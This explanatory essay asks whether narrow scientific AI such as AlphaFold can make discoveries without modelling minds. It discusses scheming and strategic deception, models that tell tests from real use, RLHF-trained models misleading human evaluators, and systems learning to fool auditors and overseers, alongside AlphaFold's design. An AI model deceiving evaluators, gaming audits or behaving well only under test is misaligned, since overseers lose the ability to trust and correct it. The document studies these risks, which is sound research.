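# Narrow scientific AI systems that make discoveries without modelling other minds

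## Scheming, models of other minds and narrow scientific systems

People build narrow scientific AI systems for one kind of scientific problem, such as predicting the shape of a protein, proving a theorem or proposing a new crystal. Each system takes a fixed kind of input and returns a fixed kind of output. General-purpose models, by contrast, learn from a broad range of human text and other data and can do many tasks, including running a whole research project. Narrow systems interest people who study AI risk because they seem to do valuable science without representing what anyone believes or wants, which would make it hard for them to manipulate people's beliefs.

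AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, is the usual example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which helps explain what the protein does. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how the program takes the amino-acid sequence and the aligned sequences of related proteins as input. It returns coordinates for every atom heavier than hydrogen and an estimate of how reliable each part of the prediction is, then stops. The input contains nothing about the user or what the user hopes to find.

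The AI Scientist, by contrast, is a research agent, meaning a general-purpose language model inside a program that lets it search, write code and run that code over many steps. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent takes a subfield of machine learning, proposes ideas, searches published papers and discards ideas too close to existing work. It then runs experiments, keeps notes in the style of a laboratory journal, writes the paper and passes it to an automated reviewer that applies the guidelines of a leading conference. For one trial, the team gave the agent the theme of a conference workshop, filtered its output by hand and submitted three manuscripts. Human reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. They gave one of the three an average score of 6.33, above the workshop's average acceptance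 threshold.

Later agents tailor their work more directly to their judges. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent puts its draft through simulated peer review, then revises it and runs more experiments if the score falls short of the venue's bar. The agent in Fujimura's *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) also chose its own question, and all five reported runs ended in a revised paper with no research input from people. Unlike a protein predictor, an agent that writes for referees plainly has a use for a model of its readers.

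### How such systems learn

Both kinds of system rely on neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Engineers choose a training objective, a formula that scores the network's output, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers, example after example, to improve the score. AlphaFold's main objective measures how far the predicted atoms lie from their positions found by experiment.

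Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of text. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) recount in *Understanding Large Language Models* that developers had previously trained each network for a single task, usually on examples labelled by people. Surprisingly, training a network to predict the next word in enough text produced models that could handle a vast range of tasks. After pretraining, developers train the model further to follow instructions and give the kinds of answers that human raters prefer.

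The choice of data probably matters as much as the objective. Human text is full of people who want things, misunderstand each other and lie, and a model can predict what a character will say next more easily if it keeps track of what the character knows. A model can't learn to do this from a database of protein sequences.

### Scheming, deception and awareness

Scheming means that an AI pursues aims of its own while hiding this from the people who train or oversee it. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) break the idea into four claims: the system has goals that diverge from people's goals; it will pursue them without instruction; it knows that they diverge, and so uses subterfuge; and it knows that it is an AI that people can prompt and train, and may try to influence how they do so. They also separate capability from propensity. A model that deceives when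 told to has the capability, but it is much harder to establish whether it tends to deceive unasked.

Strategic deception, one ingredient of scheming, means deliberately causing a false belief in someone to advance a goal. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, give the example of a chatbot that falsely tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement as a treatment for anxiety. The model could produce this same sentence for different reasons. It may lack the facts and produce something plausible, it may have learned that agreeing with users earns good ratings, or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief would serve. Only the last case is strategic, and establishing it requires evidence that the model has such an objective, represents misleading this person as a way to advance it, and chose its words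 for that reason.

*AI Deception* (2025), a survey led from Peking University, uses a wider definition that does not require intent. A signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that conflicts with the sender's own, acts reasonably on it, and thereby benefits the sender. This definition is useful for measurement, but it includes misleading behaviour from systems that do not model other minds, so it cannot be used to investigate whether deception requires such a model.

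Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is, and of whether people are training it, testing it or using it. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, distinguish a general understanding of how training and testing work from a running copy's ability to tell whether it is currently being trained or tested. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) describes five levels, from a system recognising that it is an AI to predicting its own behaviour. The safety concern applies to the top two levels, where the system reasons about how its outputs will affect its own future.

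Psychologists call the ability to track the mental states of others "theory of mind". In an AI system, a model of minds is an internal representation of what another agent believes, wants or will do, which the system uses to predict that agent.

### What a false-belief test asks for

The classic test of theory of mind uses a short story. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The person taking the test must say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back.

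Sally will look in the basket, but a system that tracks only the marble will get this wrong. The system needs one record of where the marble is and another of where Sally thinks it is, and it has to use the second to predict what she does. Children develop this ability between about four and six.

Deception also relies on the ability to represent another person's false belief. If Anne wants to keep the marble, Sally's mistake is useful to her, and she may try to preserve it. Keller and Eisenmann take up a point from the psychologists who devised the test, that a deceiver has to treat the other person's false belief as a sub-goal within a plan. A system that doesn't represent beliefs cannot form such a plan, though it can still mislead people in other ways.

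Language models do well on such stories, with odd lapses. In the studies that Keller and Eisenmann review, GPT-4, a model from 2023, solved about as many freshly written false-belief tasks as six-year-olds do. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, often failed when a researcher changed a story slightly, for instance by making a mislabelled bag transparent so that the character could see what was inside. Many of these errors went away once the story spelled out what transparency implies, which suggests that the model lacked knowledge about bags more than about beliefs. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) still describes theory of mind in language models as contested, but cites a study of 41 open models in which sensitivity to what characters know grew with model size.

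In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, gets the answer. They ran it on pairs of nearly identical stories, copied the output of a single internal component from one run into the other, and measured how far the answer shifted. Components in the middle layers detected that a record no longer matched the current state of the world, and components in later layers retrieved the answer.

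The middle group depended surprisingly little on there being a person in the story. Much the same components handled a photograph that no longer matched its scene and a variable in computer code that keeps an old value after the original changes. The pattern of effects for beliefs correlated with the pattern for code at 0.87 and with the pattern for photographs at 0.76. When the researchers added the signal from photograph stories to belief stories, it moved the model's answers slightly more than the signal from belief stories did. Transfer into the code task was much weaker, and Sahin and colleagues do not rule out additional computations that serve beliefs alone.

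Given this result, passing the test is weaker evidence of a special faculty for minds than it looks. A system trained on data without people might also already have some of the parts needed to model minds, since plenty of scientific work involves out-of-date records. This is conjecture, because the experiment used language models trained on large amounts of human text. Still, it suggests that the absence of a model of minds should be checked in each system, not assumed from its narrow purpose.

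### What a system needs in order to deceive

The most detailed list of preconditions comes from *AI Deception*, which sorts nine abilities into perceiving, planning and performing.

| Group | Ability | What it is | How it can serve deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Self-knowledge | Awareness of its own states, abilities and limits | Hiding weaknesses, anticipating oversight |
| Perceiving | World-modelling | Representing causes and simulating outcomes | Estimating whether a deception would pay |
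| Perceiving | Theory of mind | Inferring what others believe and intend | Finding a false belief worth causing |
| Perceiving | Situational awareness | Understanding its training, testing and use | Behaving well only under test |
| Planning | Long-term planning | Choosing coherent actions over a long period | Keeping a false story consistent |
| Planning | Strategic reasoning | Weighing plans against likely responses | Adapting the story as people react |
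| Planning | Goal-directedness | Holding to an objective | Supplying a reason to deceive when honesty gets in the way |
| Performing | Persuasion | Changing beliefs through communication | Making the falsehood credible |
| Performing | Tool use | Acting through software and outside services | Altering logs, working through intermediaries |

Other reviews give shorter lists. Shi and colleagues name situational awareness, goal-directed behaviour and theory of mind. Kovařík and colleagues name misalignment, strategic reasoning and situational awareness as the prerequisites for scheming. They do not list theory of mind separately, although it is hard to see how a system could reason strategically about an evaluator without representing what the evaluator will conclude. Misalignment, which means having undesirable objectives, is more a motive than an ability. *AI Deception* treats motives separately,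 under incentives, and argues that deception arises when incentives, abilities and a triggering situation coincide. On this account, an incentive that is harmless in a narrow model becomes dangerous in a system that can also plan far ahead or recognise its own circumstances.

A good scientist also needs several of the nine abilities. World-modelling is close to being the point of science. The survey gives scientific research as an example of work that needs long-term planning, and an agent without tools cannot run an experiment. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) makes the general point that models which improve at helpful long-term tasks may improve at scheming too. So the hope that narrow systems will be less able to scheme rests mainly on their lacking theory of mind, persuasion and situational awareness, which look unnecessary for at least some research.

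The dispute over how far today's general-purpose models have these abilities is partly about measurement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites experiments in which models distinguish tests from real use. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds emerging support for strategic deception but calls the evidence on situational awareness highly contested. It attributes the weakness of the overall case to immature evaluation methods. Summerfield and colleagues had earlier compared research on scheming with the 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers relied on anecdotes and skipped control conditions. None of the three works treats the lack of strong evidence as proof that the models are safe.

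### Why the order of arrival matters

If AI can be very useful before it has the abilities in the table, people can get much of the benefit with less risk. Medicine and materials research could advance with systems that cannot plan a deception, and society would have more time to learn how to oversee systems that can. Some researchers go further and argue that AI systems should be designed without models of people.

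The nonprofit LawZero has a related aim for a much broader system. Its *The Scientist AI* divides agency into affordances (what a system can do in the world), goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. It proposes limiting the first two while increasing intelligence. LawZero's announcement of a formal safety case, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), warns that training a system to imitate people and to optimise outcomes can make it goal-directed without anyone intending it.

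*AI Deception* takes nearly the opposite view. It holds that advanced reasoning and deception are so entangled that nobody can remove deception without damaging the model's core intelligence. The survey illustrates this with a Möbius strip, which has only one side, but the evidence for a strict impossibility is weaker than the image suggests. The claim concerns general advanced reasoning, so a protein predictor does not refute it. Refuting it would take a system that reasons broadly and well about the natural world without any of the social abilities.

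There is also no agreed point at which a system counts as having these abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it is still difficult to say at what threshold a model becomes likely enough to undermine human control to justify mandatory precautions.

### Four questions to ask of a system

Since the abilities come in degrees and in different mixtures, it helps to put the same questions to every system:

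- Does it represent other agents?
- Does it represent itself and its training?
- Does it pursue goals over many steps?
- Does it act in an open environment?

For AlphaFold, these questions are mostly easy to answer. Its training data consist of protein sequences and structures, which contain no agents for it to represent. It estimates the error in its own predictions, which one could call a limited form of self-knowledge, but the estimates concern the positions of atoms, not its being an AI that someone trains. Its environment is the input file, and although it passes its output back through the network several times, it does this to refine one answer and does not choose among actions in the world.

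The AI Scientist differs from narrow scientific systems in nearly every relevant respect. It searches the web, runs code it wrote and chooses which experiments to extend. Its underlying language model learned from human text, so the agent has access to whatever representations of readers, referees and AI systems that model contains. The quality of a paper does not show whether the agent used any of these representations when writing up the result.

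The questions about goals and environment apply to the whole system that the network is part of. A network that rates chess moves is a classifier when a person reads the ratings, but the same network, with the same weights, becomes a player when a program plays its top-rated move. A narrow predictor can therefore become part of a system that acts over many steps.

Capability is deliberately left out of the four questions, because the dispute is over how capable a system can be when the answer to all four is no.

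### Some science, most science, enough science

People who cite AlphaFold as evidence that AI need not model minds may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that some valuable science can be done without modelling minds. A stronger claim is that most valuable science can be done this way. The most ambitious is that enough can be done this way to transform society.

One clear example is enough to prove the modest claim, but it cannot prove a stronger one. AlphaFold is a strong candidate. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* gives open access to more than 260 million predictions, which biologists have used in work towards a malaria vaccine and for many other purposes.

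The claim about most of science concerns a proportion, so testing it requires a survey of scientific work and some way of weighing that work's value. A long list of successes would not settle it if people picked the problems because they suited the method. There is reason to suspect they did. John Moult, who co-founded the blind test that AlphaFold dominated in 2020, told Randolph (2026), in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, that DeepMind chose protein structure because it could show clearly whether it had succeeded. Much of science offers no such clear test. Even in structural biology, Moult says, several problems remain open, including how proteins change shape as they work.

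The claim that narrow systems could transform society is separate from the claim that they could do most of science, and neither implies the other. A small share of science could change the world if it included the right discoveries. And even if most research needs no model of minds, the steps that decide whether a discovery reaches anyone, such as persuading patients to join a trial, might depend on understanding people.

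## Why a system that does not model people might be safer

AlphaFold does not model people because its task does not require it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed deliberately limiting how a system far more capable than any protein predictor models people. He called this system a behaviorist genie on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment. He uses "genie" to mean an AI that carries out the tasks people give it. "Behaviorist" alludes to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which discouraged talk of what goes on inside a person's head. The genie would be extremely good at understanding matter and technology, but its designers would bar it from modelling minds in more detail than a class of approved models allows.

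### The behaviorist genie

Yudkowsky hoped that keeping an AI from modelling minds would reduce several dangers. An AI with a detailed model of its programmers could use it to deceive or manipulate them. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person who can suffer, and he and others call mistreating such a being mind crime. An AI that understands how minds work, including its own, is also better able to redesign itself to be more powerful.

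Yudkowsky also worried about an AI that models distant superintelligences, and he explained why in a collaborative online novel. One passage, which a reader reposted as *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, lists rules for a limited AI that a fictional civilisation might have to build in a hurry. Yudkowsky identifies the list as his own fiction in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*. Suppose the AI thinks it might be inside a box designed by hostile aliens, who will punish it unless its output influences its operators in a certain way. An AI that reasons carefully about what the aliens want might comply, but one that never models other minds would not consider their demands, so the threat could not influence it.

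On Arbital, Yudkowsky describes two broad ways to build the genie. One is an AI that polices its own thinking. It has to notice whenever a question about the world is becoming a question about a mind, and hand that question to one of the approved models. This is hard because people affect so much of the world. The AI would have to recognise that it is modelling people even when it is trying to predict something like the price of steel. It would also need a test without loopholes to certify that a computation is not a person. If the AI can rewrite itself, all of this would have to keep working after the changes.

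The alternative is an AI that does not improve itself, runs on algorithms its designers understand, and is designed to have little capacity for modelling people. Human monitors might approve each new subject it takes up, and never approve manipulating programmers. Yudkowsky cautions that people would struggle to stay vigilant and check every case by hand if the system opened a new area of human modelling every second.

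Today's narrow systems are closer to this hand-designed kind, but they differ from it greatly because their algorithms come from training. Nobody wrote AlphaFold's algorithm in the sense Yudkowsky had in mind. DeepMind limited what the network could learn by choosing its data and task, but did not approve each concept it learned.

Yudkowsky thought that preventing an AI from modelling people might make it safer to build while leaving it able to do something that changes the world, and he knew of few other restrictions with both properties. He acknowledged that designers would still have to solve most of the problem of making an AI accept correction, and that they would lose several obvious ways of teaching it what people value.

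Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI on human preferences, replied on Arbital that building AI that does not model people might become relevant one day, but that this was too improbable to deserve attention while more urgent problems remained. He would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. They would have to be very well coordinated, and every reasonable approach to controlling AI would also have to fail. He also doubted the benefit, arguing that if developers can control an AI only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in some other way.

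Narrow scientific systems weaken the objection that a system that does not model people would be less useful, though only for the tasks they cover. DeepMind gave up nothing by leaving people out of AlphaFold's data. It is harder to answer the objection that keeping a system from modelling people has little benefit, because a system that would manipulate people if it understood them already has bad aims.

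Christiano returned to the subject in 2021, in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*. He worries that an AI trained to answer questions will learn to predict what a human would say instead of answering honestly. Hiding facts about people from the AI would make this harder, but he expects leaks, because any human artefact carries some information about how people think. He also objects that the method is a form of "security through obscurity", because it works only while a fixed set of facts stays hidden from a system that keeps getting better at inferring them. He would revisit it if other approaches failed, but was "not nearly that desperate yet".

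In 2023, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to advanced AI development, but said he might make one exception for systems that learn only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, are not trained on text from the internet, and do not reach the point of talking or planning. He said he would drop the exception immediately if it complicated the halt.

### Audits by people the system has learned to please

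*Thoughts on Human Models*, by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019), makes the fullest case for caution. The paper uses "human model" for anything a system learns about human preferences, approval or behaviour in order to predict or imitate them. The term covers more than models of minds. A network that predicts whether a person will approve a design counts, even if it represents nothing about what that person believes.

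Suppose a city wants an advanced AI to design its mass transit system. The developers aren't sure the AI is safe, so they first run it on invented city data and inspect its designs, which look sensible and come with supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the developers should ask how the AI came to produce designs that look sensible. If it knows about transit and nothing about its inspectors, the designs' appearance is fairly strong evidence that they are good. If it has learned what inspectors approve of, the designs may look good partly because the AI used that knowledge.

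Suppose 100 of every 1,000 designs are good and an auditor passes 90% of them. The auditor also passes 5% of the bad designs if the system has not learned what auditors like, but 60% if it has. Alongside the 90 good designs, the auditor would therefore pass 45 bad ones in the first case and 540 in the second.

| | Independent audit | System has learned what auditors like |
|---|---|---|
| Good designs that pass | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
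| Bad designs that pass | 45 of 900 | 540 of 900 |
| Chance that a passed design is good | 90/135 = 0.67 | 90/630 = 0.14 |

In general, if a share *g* of designs is good, and the auditor passes a share *t* of the good ones and *f* of the bad ones, a passed design is good with probability *gt* / (*gt* + (1 − *g*)*f*). The audit's strength depends on the ratio of *t* to *f*, which is 18 in the independent case and 1.5 in the other. At a ratio of 1, a passed design would be good 10% of the time, the same as with no audit.

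Adding more auditors of the same kind helps little. If a second auditor has the same 90% and 60% pass rates and makes mistakes independently of the first, a design that both pass has a 0.20 probability of being good. It takes about seven such auditors to match one independent audit. Real auditors would probably do worse, since people tend to be misled by the same things.

The calculation favours Kumar and Garrabrant in one respect, because it holds the share of good designs fixed. An AI that understands people might design better transit. For a design that passes to be as likely to be good as in the independent case, about 57% of the AI's designs would have to be good, up from 10%. That is a big improvement, but perhaps not an absurd one, and Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it seems difficult even to specify a transit system without modelling the people who will use it.

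They caution that debugging selects for designs that fool the audit, even if no version of the system knows anything about people, because developers reject the flawed designs they spot, alter the system and try again. With the independent auditor above, a team that makes only one attempt has a 4.5% chance of ending up with a bad design that passed. If the team keeps trying until a design passes, the chance rises to one in three, assuming each attempt is independent of the previous ones. Debugging could raise it further, because developers fix the faults that the auditor noticed and leave the ones that the auditor missed.

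Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the pressure inside the system. Developers repeat the debugging loop a limited number of times, whereas a system that optimises against a human model encounters the auditor's preferences over and over. They compare it to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers. As the student's marks rise, they become a worse measure of whether the student knows the subject.

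Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure something similar with real evaluators. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that score well with an automatic stand-in for human approval. The team applied it to two small language models, one that answered questions about long stories and one that wrote programs. People judged outputs from before and after the training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, which is the *f* of the calculation, rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the story task, from 47% to 70% in another and from 30% to 48% in programming.

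The size of the effect is in doubt, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code. In about 87% of cases, the story model was given too little of the story to work out the answer, and the network that scored its answers was given none of it. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it is unsurprising if it learns to sound convincing. Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults in one version of the story task and switched to a newer model that could take in the whole text. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the score no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, and they accept that training on human approval creates some incentive to mislead.

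The dispute fits a condition that Kumar and Garrabrant had already stated. They expect an AI that models humans to fool people to the extent that producing a good design is harder than producing a bad one that looks good. If the system can win approval by being right, it may well do that. Frontier research could resemble the broken experiment more than the repaired one, because right answers are rare there and the judges are often short of time.

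### Bugs, manipulation and minds inside the model

Developers with a sound theory of safe AI may still implement it incorrectly, so they should want every system close to the intended one to be safe too. Kumar and Garrabrant expect a bug to change how a system's behaviour depends on its knowledge. If that knowledge includes a detailed account of what people want, the faulty behaviour can depend on that too. Their toy example is a flipped sign. If an AI optimises an objective without limit by mistake, it would be better for that objective to be abstract, like puzzle solving, than close to human preferences, which a flipped sign would reverse.

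*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports a small accident of this type. Researchers were training a language model to write text with positive sentiment when a code change flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the change also flipped the sign of a penalty that keeps the model close to natural language, so the model wrote fluent text that was as negative as possible.

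A sign error in a program that proposes crystals would lead it to propose unstable ones, which nobody would bother to make. But a program can still be dangerous without modelling minds. A drug-design program that scores molecules for toxicity would search for poisons if the sign of that score were reversed.

According to the list in Yudkowsky's novel, designers should not write a complete account of human values into a rushed AI, even if they could, because a single flipped sign would make an AI that maximises those values minimise them instead. Such an account would also be useful to an extortionist. Kumar and Garrabrant note that if an AI cares about satisfying people's values and has poor security, other actors can threaten those values to get what they want from it.

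A system that models people needs less of a malfunction to start manipulating them than a system that does not. With a good psychological model, it can predict which mistakes people will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will respond to what it does. It can use the same predictions to serve people or to hide things from them. Kumar and Garrabrant concluded in 2019 that human modelling is very close to human manipulation in the space of possible designs, but they did not say how to measure this closeness.

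Their concerns about mind crime and unexpected agents are more speculative, because both assume that predicting people well tends to create something like a person inside the system. If a model of a human shares whatever makes humans matter morally, running it carelessly could itself be wrong. And the best way to predict someone who plans may be to run a planner, so a system that predicts human preferences might develop a part with its own aims. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models make this only slightly more likely. Sahin and colleagues found an overlap between beliefs and out-of-date photographs, which is far from simulating a person and gives some reason to keep the estimate small for now, though a far more capable system might track beliefs differently.

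Kumar and Garrabrant do not consider their arguments decisive. They advise projects to decide early whether to use human models, and then either to use them very well or to avoid them altogether.

### Telling thoughts about physics from thoughts about people

By 2021 Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, had come to think that the 2019 article left out the strongest reason, which concerns oversight. He explained it in a recorded conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind.

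Anyone who oversees an AI by inspecting its internal workings has to decide which kinds of thinking to allow. Garrabrant guesses that after twenty years of serious effort, people might be able to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people. He sees no hope of telling whether a system that models people is doing so honestly or to manipulate them, so he would forbid all modelling of people. He considers modelling people close to manipulating them mainly because an overseer can't tell the two apart.

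Earlier researchers built a detector that used a model's internal activity to identify flawed code, and it worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write such code. Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on their own programming model, which wrote misleading programs as a side effect of training for approval, and it did little better than chance. They tested only one method on one model, and Chandna and colleagues also found faults in that model's training. Still, a detector that works on planted deception evidently won't automatically work on deception that training produces unintentionally.

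It would also be hard to check that a system does not model people. An obvious test is to train a second network to extract facts about people from the first network's internal states, and to treat failure as a sign that the facts are absent. *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* discusses a problem with this test. If the second network is powerful, it may learn the facts by itself, so its correct answers would not show whether the first network had them. A weak one may miss facts that the first network holds in a disguised form.

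Shah agreed that oversight gets harder as a task gets closer to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic about overseeing such tasks. He mainly argued that how much an AI models people depends far more on its task than on the source of its feedback. An AI that learns physics under human supervision would have little reason to learn about its supervisors, while one that learns marketing would have to learn about people no matter who or what graded its work.

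Garrabrant answered that supervision carries information about people, and Shah came to agree, at least where people judge the reasoning as well as the result. A result can be right or wrong regardless of anyone's opinion, but every standard we have for good reasoning reflects human habits of thought, so a system that learns from judgements of its reasoning will also learn about the judges. Shah guessed that such feedback might increase the information about people in a physics system tenfold (he admitted making up the number) and in a marketing system by perhaps 1%.

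He would still keep human feedback on reasoning. A system that learns only from results has to develop its reasoning through something like evolution, and it may arrive at methods that its overseers don't understand and wouldn't accept. Human feedback guards against this, and a developer who removes it to keep the system ignorant of people loses that protection. Garrabrant accepted that the danger is real. He called the two risks different in kind and did not claim to know which is greater.

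Shah also expected the protection to weaken as systems became smarter. A system somewhat smarter than people probably couldn't successfully betray them without understanding them. But a vastly smarter one with goals might seek more resources, study the outside world to get them, and learn about people very quickly in the process. Garrabrant said he didn't want anyone to rely on the approach forever.

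*MONA* (2025) describes a later training method that makes this trade-off more concrete. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for rewards that arrive much later, so a system can learn a long plan that nobody understands. MONA removes that credit. The system chooses each action to maximise *r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ, where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. It therefore has little incentive to learn a multi-step trick unless each step looks useful to the overseer. It can still win approval for a single step that doesn't deserve it, which *MONA* treats as the easier problem. But the audit problem returns here, because the overseer's preferences now shape the training signal at every step.

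Garrabrant and Shah disagreed more about the alternatives than about these risks. Garrabrant is pessimistic about every plan he knows, including human oversight, so he wants researchers to look into one whose risks nobody has measured. Shah expects oversight to work reasonably well and doubts that a general scientific reasoner could learn without people, so he would not put resources into trying. He does favour steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, which he considers roughly independent of the technical research.

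## How protein-structure predictors work and what they represent

Shah's claim that a system's task largely determines how much it learns about people is easy to examine in protein-structure prediction, because the task has almost nothing to do with people and DeepMind published AlphaFold's design in detail. This section starts with the 2021 version, AlphaFold 2, because many later predictors borrow its main ideas.

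### From a sequence to a shape

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and call each position in the chain a residue. Given such a string, AlphaFold 2 first uses standard programs to search databases for related proteins, from the same protein in another species to very distant relatives, and line them up so that corresponding residues share a column. Jumper and colleagues built one of these databases for this purpose, from more than two billion protein sequences. If experimenters have already solved the structure of a related protein, the network can use that too.

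The relatives contain hints about which residues touch. Suppose residues 2 and 9 sit next to each other in the folded protein. Residue 2 is lysine (K), which carries a positive charge, and residue 9 is glutamate (E), which carries a negative one, so they attract each other and help hold the fold together. A mutation that turns the lysine into glutamate puts two negative charges side by side, and they push apart. The protein may still work well enough for the organism to survive, and a later mutation that turns residue 9 into lysine repairs the damage. After many generations, four relatives might look like this:

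| Relative | Residue 2 | Residue 5 | Residue 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | K (+) | L | E (−) |
| B | K (+) | V | E (−) |
| C | E (−) | L | K (+) |
| D | E (−) | V | K (+) |

Residues 2 and 9 always have opposite charges, whereas residue 5 switches between leucine (L) and valine (V) regardless of the other two. If K and E were equally likely at both positions and the positions varied independently, all four relatives would show opposite charges one time in 16. With thirty relatives, all would show them about one time in a billion. The real odds are less extreme because relatives inherit many of their letters from shared ancestors, so they aren't independent observations. Two residues can also vary together without touching, for example because both touch a third.

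Earlier methods used hand-chosen statistics to separate contacts from these other causes. Jumper and colleagues let the network learn to do this. During training, they hid or altered some letters of the alignment and had the network restore them. It can restore them better if it learns which columns depend on each other.

AlphaFold 2 works on two tables of numbers. One represents the alignment, with a row for each sequence and a column for each residue. The other, the pair representation, has an entry for every pair of residues, so a protein of 300 residues has 90,000 entries. Each entry is a list of numbers describing how the two residues relate.

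DeepMind's Evoformer, a stack of 48 processing blocks, updates both tables. Each block combines every pair of columns in the alignment, adds up the results across the relatives and passes the sum to the entry for that pair. This is how a pattern like the one in residues 2 and 9 reaches the pair representation.

The block then updates each pair's entry using the entries for the other two sides of every triangle the pair forms with a third residue. If residue A is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B and B is 5 from C, then A and C cannot be more than 10 apart. No rule in the program enforces this limit, but the triangle updates make consistent distances easier to learn. The network also uses the pair table when processing the alignment, so a partly formed shape helps it interpret the evolutionary evidence.

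Next, the structure module turns the tables into coordinates. It treats the backbone of each residue as a small rigid triangle of three atoms. *AlphaFold2 and its applications in the fields of biology and medicine* describes how the triangles all start at the same point, facing the same way, and eight rounds of updates then move and turn them into place. Neighbouring residues don't have to stay attached during the updates, so the module can correct one part of the protein without moving the rest. A conventional physics program then fixes any impossible bonds, but this doesn't make the structure measurably more accurate.

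The network then feeds its output back in and runs again, a step DeepMind calls recycling. To see how the shape develops, Jumper and colleagues trained extra structure modules to produce a structure after every Evoformer block, giving 192 snapshots over four passes. For one bacterial protein, the right shape appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network kept rearranging pieces through nearly all its layers.

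AlphaFold 2 returns a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each residue along with the coordinates. The score predicts how well the distances around that residue will match those in an experimental structure. For 10,795 protein chains whose structures were published after the training data ended, the correlation between a chain's average score and the actual accuracy of its predicted structure was 0.76.

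### What the training rewards

The training structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where experimenters deposit the structures they solve. Solving one can take months or years, and by 2021 experimenters had solved the structures of about 100,000 distinct proteins. Jumper and colleagues used structures released up to April 2018. They then used a trained network to predict the structures of about 356,000 more proteins, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network from scratch on a mix of experimental structures and these predictions, with the predictions making up three-quarters of the examples.

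The main training objective is the frame-aligned point error, or FAPE. To compute it, lay the predicted structure over the experimental one so that a single residue matches exactly in position and orientation. Measure how far each atom is from where it should be, repeat for every residue, and take the average:

FAPE = (1 / *NM*) Σₖ Σᵢ min(*c*, |*p*ₖᵢ − *q*ₖᵢ|)

Here *p*ₖᵢ = *R*ₖ⁻¹(*x*ᵢ − *t*ₖ) is the predicted position of atom *i* as measured from residue *k*, where *x*ᵢ is the atom's predicted position and *t*ₖ and *R*ₖ are the residue's predicted position and orientation. The term *q*ₖᵢ is the same quantity in the experimental structure, and the sum runs over *N* residues and *M* atoms. The cap *c* keeps a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the total. Measuring from each residue's position and orientation also makes the objective distinguish a protein from its mirror image, which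 has the same distances between atoms.

Smaller terms in the objective reward the network for restoring hidden letters, predicting distances between residues, estimating its own accuracy and avoiding impossible bonds.

A model of the user would not reduce any of these errors. Since the input contains no information about the user, two people who submit the same sequence get the same prediction, apart from random variation between runs. The confidence score is the only output that resembles a claim addressed to someone, and an inflated score could mislead a biologist. But training compares the score with the measured accuracy and ignores whether anyone believes it. A biologist who checks a prediction against a new experiment is doing an independent audit in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense, because the network has learned nothing about what auditors like.

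The data contain faint traces of the people who produced them. Jumper and colleagues point out that AlphaFold learns to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, which depends partly on which proteins experimenters choose and how they prepare them. The network often arranges a protein as if an absent metal ion or other binding partner were present, because the deposited structures usually include it. Christiano's warning that any human artefact carries information about people therefore applies even here. But this information concerns laboratory habits, and the network can reproduce their effects without representing anyone's beliefs.

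### The 2020 test

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, is the field's blind test. Every two years, the organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have solved or are about to solve but have not made public (CASP, 2026). Research groups submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental structures. The groups therefore cannot look up the answers, although a target may still resemble a public structure.

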